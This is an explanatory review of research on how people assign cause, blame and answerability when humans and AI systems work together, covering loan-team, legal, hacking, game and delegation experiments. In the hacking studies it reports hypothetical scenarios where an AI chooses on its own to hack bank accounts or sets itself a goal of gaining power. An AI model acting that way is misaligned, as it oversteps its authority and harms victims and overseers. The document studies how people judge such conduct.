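Suppose a bank's software misreads a payslip, a loan officer approves the loan without opening the file, and the customer can't repay it. The software's error helped cause the harm. The officer is blameworthy if she could and should have checked the file. The bank is answerable, meaning it has to explain what happened and compensate the customer, even if its managers did nothing wrong.

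"Responsibility" can mean several things, including cause and blame, and participants tell these two apart when researchers ask about each. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI that obeys a person's order to hack bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 62 for causing the losses and 47 for blame. They rated the person at 82 for cause and 87 for blame.

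Researchers have paid less attention to answerability. *Who Is Responsible?* argues that a robot's errors may create expectations about who should repair the damage, and that these expectations could fall unfairly on already disadvantaged groups.

### One slider or two ratings

Some researchers ask participants to divide responsibility on a single slider with one team member at each end, much as the authorship scale described earlier divided credit. Others ask participants to rate each member separately, with no fixed total.

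The choice can change the conclusion. In this invented example, participants rate each member's blame from 0 to 100, and the last column shows where a slider would end up if people divided blame in the same proportions:

| Team | Person's blame | Partner's blame | Person's share on a slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Person and AI, version 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Person and AI, version 2 | 45 | 30 | 60 |

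On the slider, an AI partner would add 10 points to the person's responsibility in both versions. In the separate ratings, people blame the person exactly as much as before in version 1 and less in version 2. The slider is still useful for some purposes, such as predicting how people would split a fine between two members.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that people will blame the machine rather than themselves. Jia, Wu and Sundar, in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, apply the self-serving bias, the habit of taking credit for success and blaming failure on something else, to work with technology. Some support comes from individuals who used AI as a tool. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with open access to ChatGPT tended to take credit for correct answers and hold the AI responsible for errors.

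The rival prediction is that blame will fall on the human because the machine seems to lack autonomy, the freedom to act otherwise. People blame an employee less for following orders than for acting independently, and they may see an AI as only following orders. In the working paper *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) collect three conditions for holding someone responsible: the person must help to cause the outcome, choose freely and be able to consider the consequences. They argue that a computer meets only the first. Their claim about the third is more debatable now that language models can discuss an action's likely consequences.

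Robots seem to get more blame when they are autonomous. Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved* reports on a study in which 164 people read about failures of human-robot teams and assigned blame to the worker, the robot and the surroundings. According to the study's abstract, which Inverse quotes, an autonomous robot received almost as much blame as the human, while a robot without autonomy received almost as little as the surroundings.

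### The loan team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tests the two predictions most directly, in four vignette studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about an employee who processes loan applications in a team of two, with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal audit then finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Nothing in the text indicates which member was at fault.

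Participants divided responsibility between the two members with sliders. Some imagined that they were the employee, and others judged somebody else. The table shows the employee's share out of 100:

| Study | Whose share | AI partner | Human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2, falsified information | Another person's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, filing error | Another person's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
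| 3 | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | Another person's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

The largest difference is given as 14.2 points in the paper's overview and 13.2 in its main text, but only 13.2 fits the overall effect.

The human's share was higher with an AI partner in every comparison, whether the mistake was serious or trivial. In Study 4, people assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less than they assigned to an employee called Jo in the same position. This gap was about as large with an AI partner as with a human one, because the AI partner raised both shares by roughly 10 points. Nyilasy and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the effect is strong enough to override the self-serving bias.

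In Study 1, people with an AI partner still gave themselves slightly less than half the responsibility on average, although the sample is too small to distinguish 47.8 from an even split. Their answers varied more than those of people with a human partner, with a standard deviation of 33 points compared with 24. Answers spread evenly over the whole slider would have a standard deviation of about 29, so many people must have chosen positions near the ends. Some apparently took nearly all the responsibility and others almost none.

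Because the sliders record only each party's share of the blame, the studies can't show whether people blamed the human more or only blamed the AI less. Participants also could not assign responsibility to the bank or to the company that built the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, but all four gave the same result, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. It is less certain that the result applies outside an imagined bank. Accepting half the responsibility in a questionnaire has no consequences, whereas an employee who might lose their job has a strong reason to blame the software. Each team also had only one person and one AI. If two people had worked with the AI, they might have shared the extra responsibility or blamed each other.

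### Is autonomy the reason?

In Study 2, participants also used sliders to compare how independently the two members could act. Nyilasy and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. With an AI partner, the human's relative autonomy was 17.6 points higher. Each extra point of autonomy went with 0.30 points more responsibility, so the part of the effect that passes through autonomy is

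17.6 × 0.30 ≈ 5.3 points

The whole effect was 12.15 points. Autonomy therefore accounts for less than half of it, and the remaining 6.8 points need another explanation.

Even the 5.3 points may be too high. Participants rated autonomy after they had divided responsibility, so some may have adjusted the second answer to justify the first. The researchers did not vary the AI's autonomy, which would have been a stronger test.

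Studies 3 and 4 tested two other explanations. In Study 3, having an AI partner did not clearly increase the threat people felt to their self-worth (p = 0.182), and people who did feel threatened took less responsibility. In Study 4, participants rated their partner's mental abilities, such as telling right from wrong and making plans. They rated the AI about 3.6 out of 7 and human partners 4.6 to 5.0, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility (p = 0.168).

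The researchers conclude that perceived autonomy mediates the effect and that mind perception does not, but they measured the two differently. The autonomy sliders had the same two members at their ends as the responsibility sliders, so people who tend to push sliders far would create a correlation between the two sets of ratings. The questions about mind used a separate seven-point scale and covered only the partner, which makes such a correlation less likely. Carro and Lagnado also cite work by Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the humans less accountable.

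### When the AI does more of the work

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, appear to contradict the loan studies. They had 300 people read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. A human reviewer and an AI had worked on it together, and each participant read one of three descriptions of the AI's part. Participants then rated both on separate seven-point scales:

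| What the AI did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Wrote a recommendation that the human could revise or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the human mainly looked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

As the AI did more, people held it more responsible and the human less. The AI's rating rose by 2.77 points and the human's fell by only 1.69, so the total responsibility people assigned also rose. A single slider dividing responsibility between the two would have hidden this increase, because it records only shares. With each rating measured from the bottom of its scale, the human's share falls from 82 to 43 per cent, which looks like a simple transfer.

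The three descriptions changed the AI's work, the human's authority and the human's chances to step in all at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The responsibility score also averages questions about blame, accountability and legal duty. If a reader thought the reviewer in the last row had a full legal duty but deserved little blame, the average would hide the difference.

Liu and Li kept 100 people in each of three conditions from 318 candidates, and they can't reconstruct why they left out the other 18. Leaving them out is unlikely to have produced differences this large.

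The study had no condition in which the reviewer worked with a human colleague. It can therefore show how blame depends on what the AI does, but not whether an AI partner is blamed more or less than a person would be in the same role.

### Swapping the roles

Carro and Lagnado made that comparison by swapping the human and the AI. In some of their scenarios, one party orders the other to make money by hacking bank accounts. In others, one party asks only for money, and the other decides to get it by hacking. These are the average blame ratings, on separate scales from 0 to 100:

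| What happened | Human's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When only the human or only the AI chose the crime, that party received more of the blame. When both knowingly took part, the human received more blame in either role. Ratings of who caused the losses followed the same pattern.

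The table shows that humans got more blame than AIs in the same role. A human who decided to hack got 20 points more than an AI that did so, and a human who followed an order to hack got 40 points more (87 versus 47). The larger gap for following an order fits the autonomy account well, because a person can refuse a criminal order, and many people may doubt that an AI can.

In another scenario, the AI set its own goal of gaining power and hacked the accounts to pay for it. It received no more blame (73) than the AI that had only chosen the means (74), although it was far more autonomous. The human still received 49. Perhaps people stop distinguishing between levels of autonomy once an AI has chosen to commit the crime.

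The swapped scenarios came from a later study with new participants, so participants were not randomly assigned to read the original or swapped version. The new participants were also about seven years older on average. An AI ordering a person to rob a bank is a strange scenario, and participants may have blamed the person partly for obeying a machine.

### Adding more parties

Carro and Lagnado also included the AI's developer, a company that had either ignored its own safety tests or never run them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses. Their ratings of the human user fell, especially when the user had asked only for money, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

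In another study, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the split lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions. Participants rated each party separately and could have left the user at 50, but they seem to have divided the blame among the parties.

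If the same happens in real groups, a person who works with several AI agents may get less blame for the same mistake than a person who works with one. These comparisons also involve participants from different studies, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain.

### How role and autonomy could explain the differences

The loan and legal studies gave participants different information about who did what. The loan vignettes didn't specify this, so participants had to guess. Many probably assumed that the software followed its instructions and that the employee could have overruled it. The legal vignettes describe each role, and in the last one the human does little more than confirm the AI's work. People may assume the human was in charge when they have no details, and drop that assumption when they read otherwise.

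Studies of vehicles fit this explanation. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that blame moved to other parties as human drivers or soldiers became less involved in the harm (*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*). The driver of a partly automated car still has to watch the road. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study of almost 5,000 people, who blamed the driver more than the car when both had made mistakes.

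*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such difference when the human and the machine each acted autonomously. In three vignette studies with 628 people, participants blamed whoever had broken a rule, whether person or machine. This is hard to reconcile with the hacking scenarios, in which a human who chose the crime got more blame than an AI that did the same. One possible reason is that hacking a bank suggests criminal intent, which people may attribute more readily to a human than to an AI, whereas a traffic or medical error doesn't require such intent.

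Researchers could test the explanation by stating in the loan vignette whether the AI had the final say and whether the employee was allowed to overrule it. If people were only filling in missing information, the extra responsibility they assign to the human should shrink or disappear when the AI decides and the employee is not allowed to overrule it.

### Correcting the wrong mistake

A person who works with several AI agents also has to figure out which of them was wrong. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, where 26 people each played six rounds of a naval battle game. In each round, the player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend the player's carrier, and another how many to send to attack the enemy's.

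Both advisers gave imperfect advice. The defence adviser tended to send aircraft out immediately and together, but players scored best when they sent them late and one by one. The timing of attacks mattered less. Players could see the running scores during play, but it was hard to trace a loss to one of many earlier decisions.

After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late. They did this much less often after a good game (p = 0.002 for the difference in pattern). Many left their defence as it was, although changing it would have helped more. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser.

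The players' choices are weak evidence of blame. A player who thinks "I lost because my carrier was undefended" may hold back attacking aircraft as a precaution, without blaming the attack adviser. After each game, the researchers asked players about their trust in each adviser and about wrong suggestions, but they have not analysed the answers. Their statistical tests also appear to treat each change of strategy as independent, although the same 26 people made all the changes.

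The game does show that people can draw the wrong lesson from a failure when several agents contribute to it. A player who corrects the attack but keeps following the defence adviser will probably lose again for the same reason. Reviewing each decision after the game might help, as feedback on individual answers seems to help people judge when an AI is right.

### Sharing a selfish decision with a computer

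Responsibility also matters before anything goes wrong, because people who feel less responsible may behave worse. Kirchkamp and Strobel tested this with real money in *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (published in 2019). The 2018 working paper gives the details of the experiment, which had 399 participants in Jena, Germany.

A decision-maker chose between a fair division, which gave everybody €10, and a selfish one, which gave the decision-maker €12 and a passive recipient €2. Some people decided alone. Others decided with another person, and the selfish division took effect only if both chose it.

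In the third condition, a computer made the second person's choice. That person stayed in the group and still received the money, so each group had three people and a computer. Participants knew that the computer chose the selfish option as often as people had in earlier sessions, so they could expect a computer partner to be as selfish as a human one.

Before learning the result, decision-makers rated their responsibility for the outcome and how guilty they would feel if the selfish division took effect. These are the differences on a scale from 0 to 100, with 95 per cent intervals:

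| Comparison | Responsibility | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone, compared with a human partner | +14.1 (7.6 to 20.5) | +5.0 (−6.1 to 16.1) |
| Computer partner, compared with a human partner | −2.4 (−8.9 to 4.2) | +0.9 (−10.4 to 12.2) |

Sharing the decision with a computer made people feel less responsible, by about as much as sharing it with a person did. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected people to feel more responsible with a computer than with a person, as the autonomy account predicts. The interval rules out an increase of more than about 4 points. In the loan studies, people gave themselves a share of responsibility 7 to 10 points larger when their partner was an AI. But they divided responsibility on a slider, so they could give the AI a smaller share without feeling more responsible themselves.

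People with a computer partner felt 18.7 points more responsible for one thing, the earnings of the person whose choice the computer had made. This seems reasonable, since that person could no longer influence the result.

In a conference version of the paper, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, but the later abstracts report none. The working paper has results that could support either statement, depending on the question, so citing the abstract alone could mislead.

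### Did feeling less responsible change what people did?

This experiment shows no clear sign that the 14-point drop in felt responsibility changed how people behaved. Selfish choices were least common among people who decided alone, more common among those who decided with a computer and most common among those who decided with another person, but these differences could be due to chance. Each condition had only about 61 active decision-makers, so a difference of up to 18 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The drop may have had a modest effect or none at all.

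People may behave differently when they can choose whether to involve a machine. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient and could involve ChatGPT in the decision, although this made the experiment much longer. About 35 per cent did so, and they gave significantly less than the others. However, people who already intended to keep the money may have been the ones who chose to involve the AI, so it may not have made anyone more selfish.

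*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person.

Taking an AI's advice does not seem to protect people from blame as much as delegating the decision to it. Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, found that people saw selfish decision-makers as more responsible when they had followed advice from an AI rather than a human, but punished them equally in both cases. The two experiments may have had different results because an adviser leaves the final decision to the person, while a delegate makes it for them.
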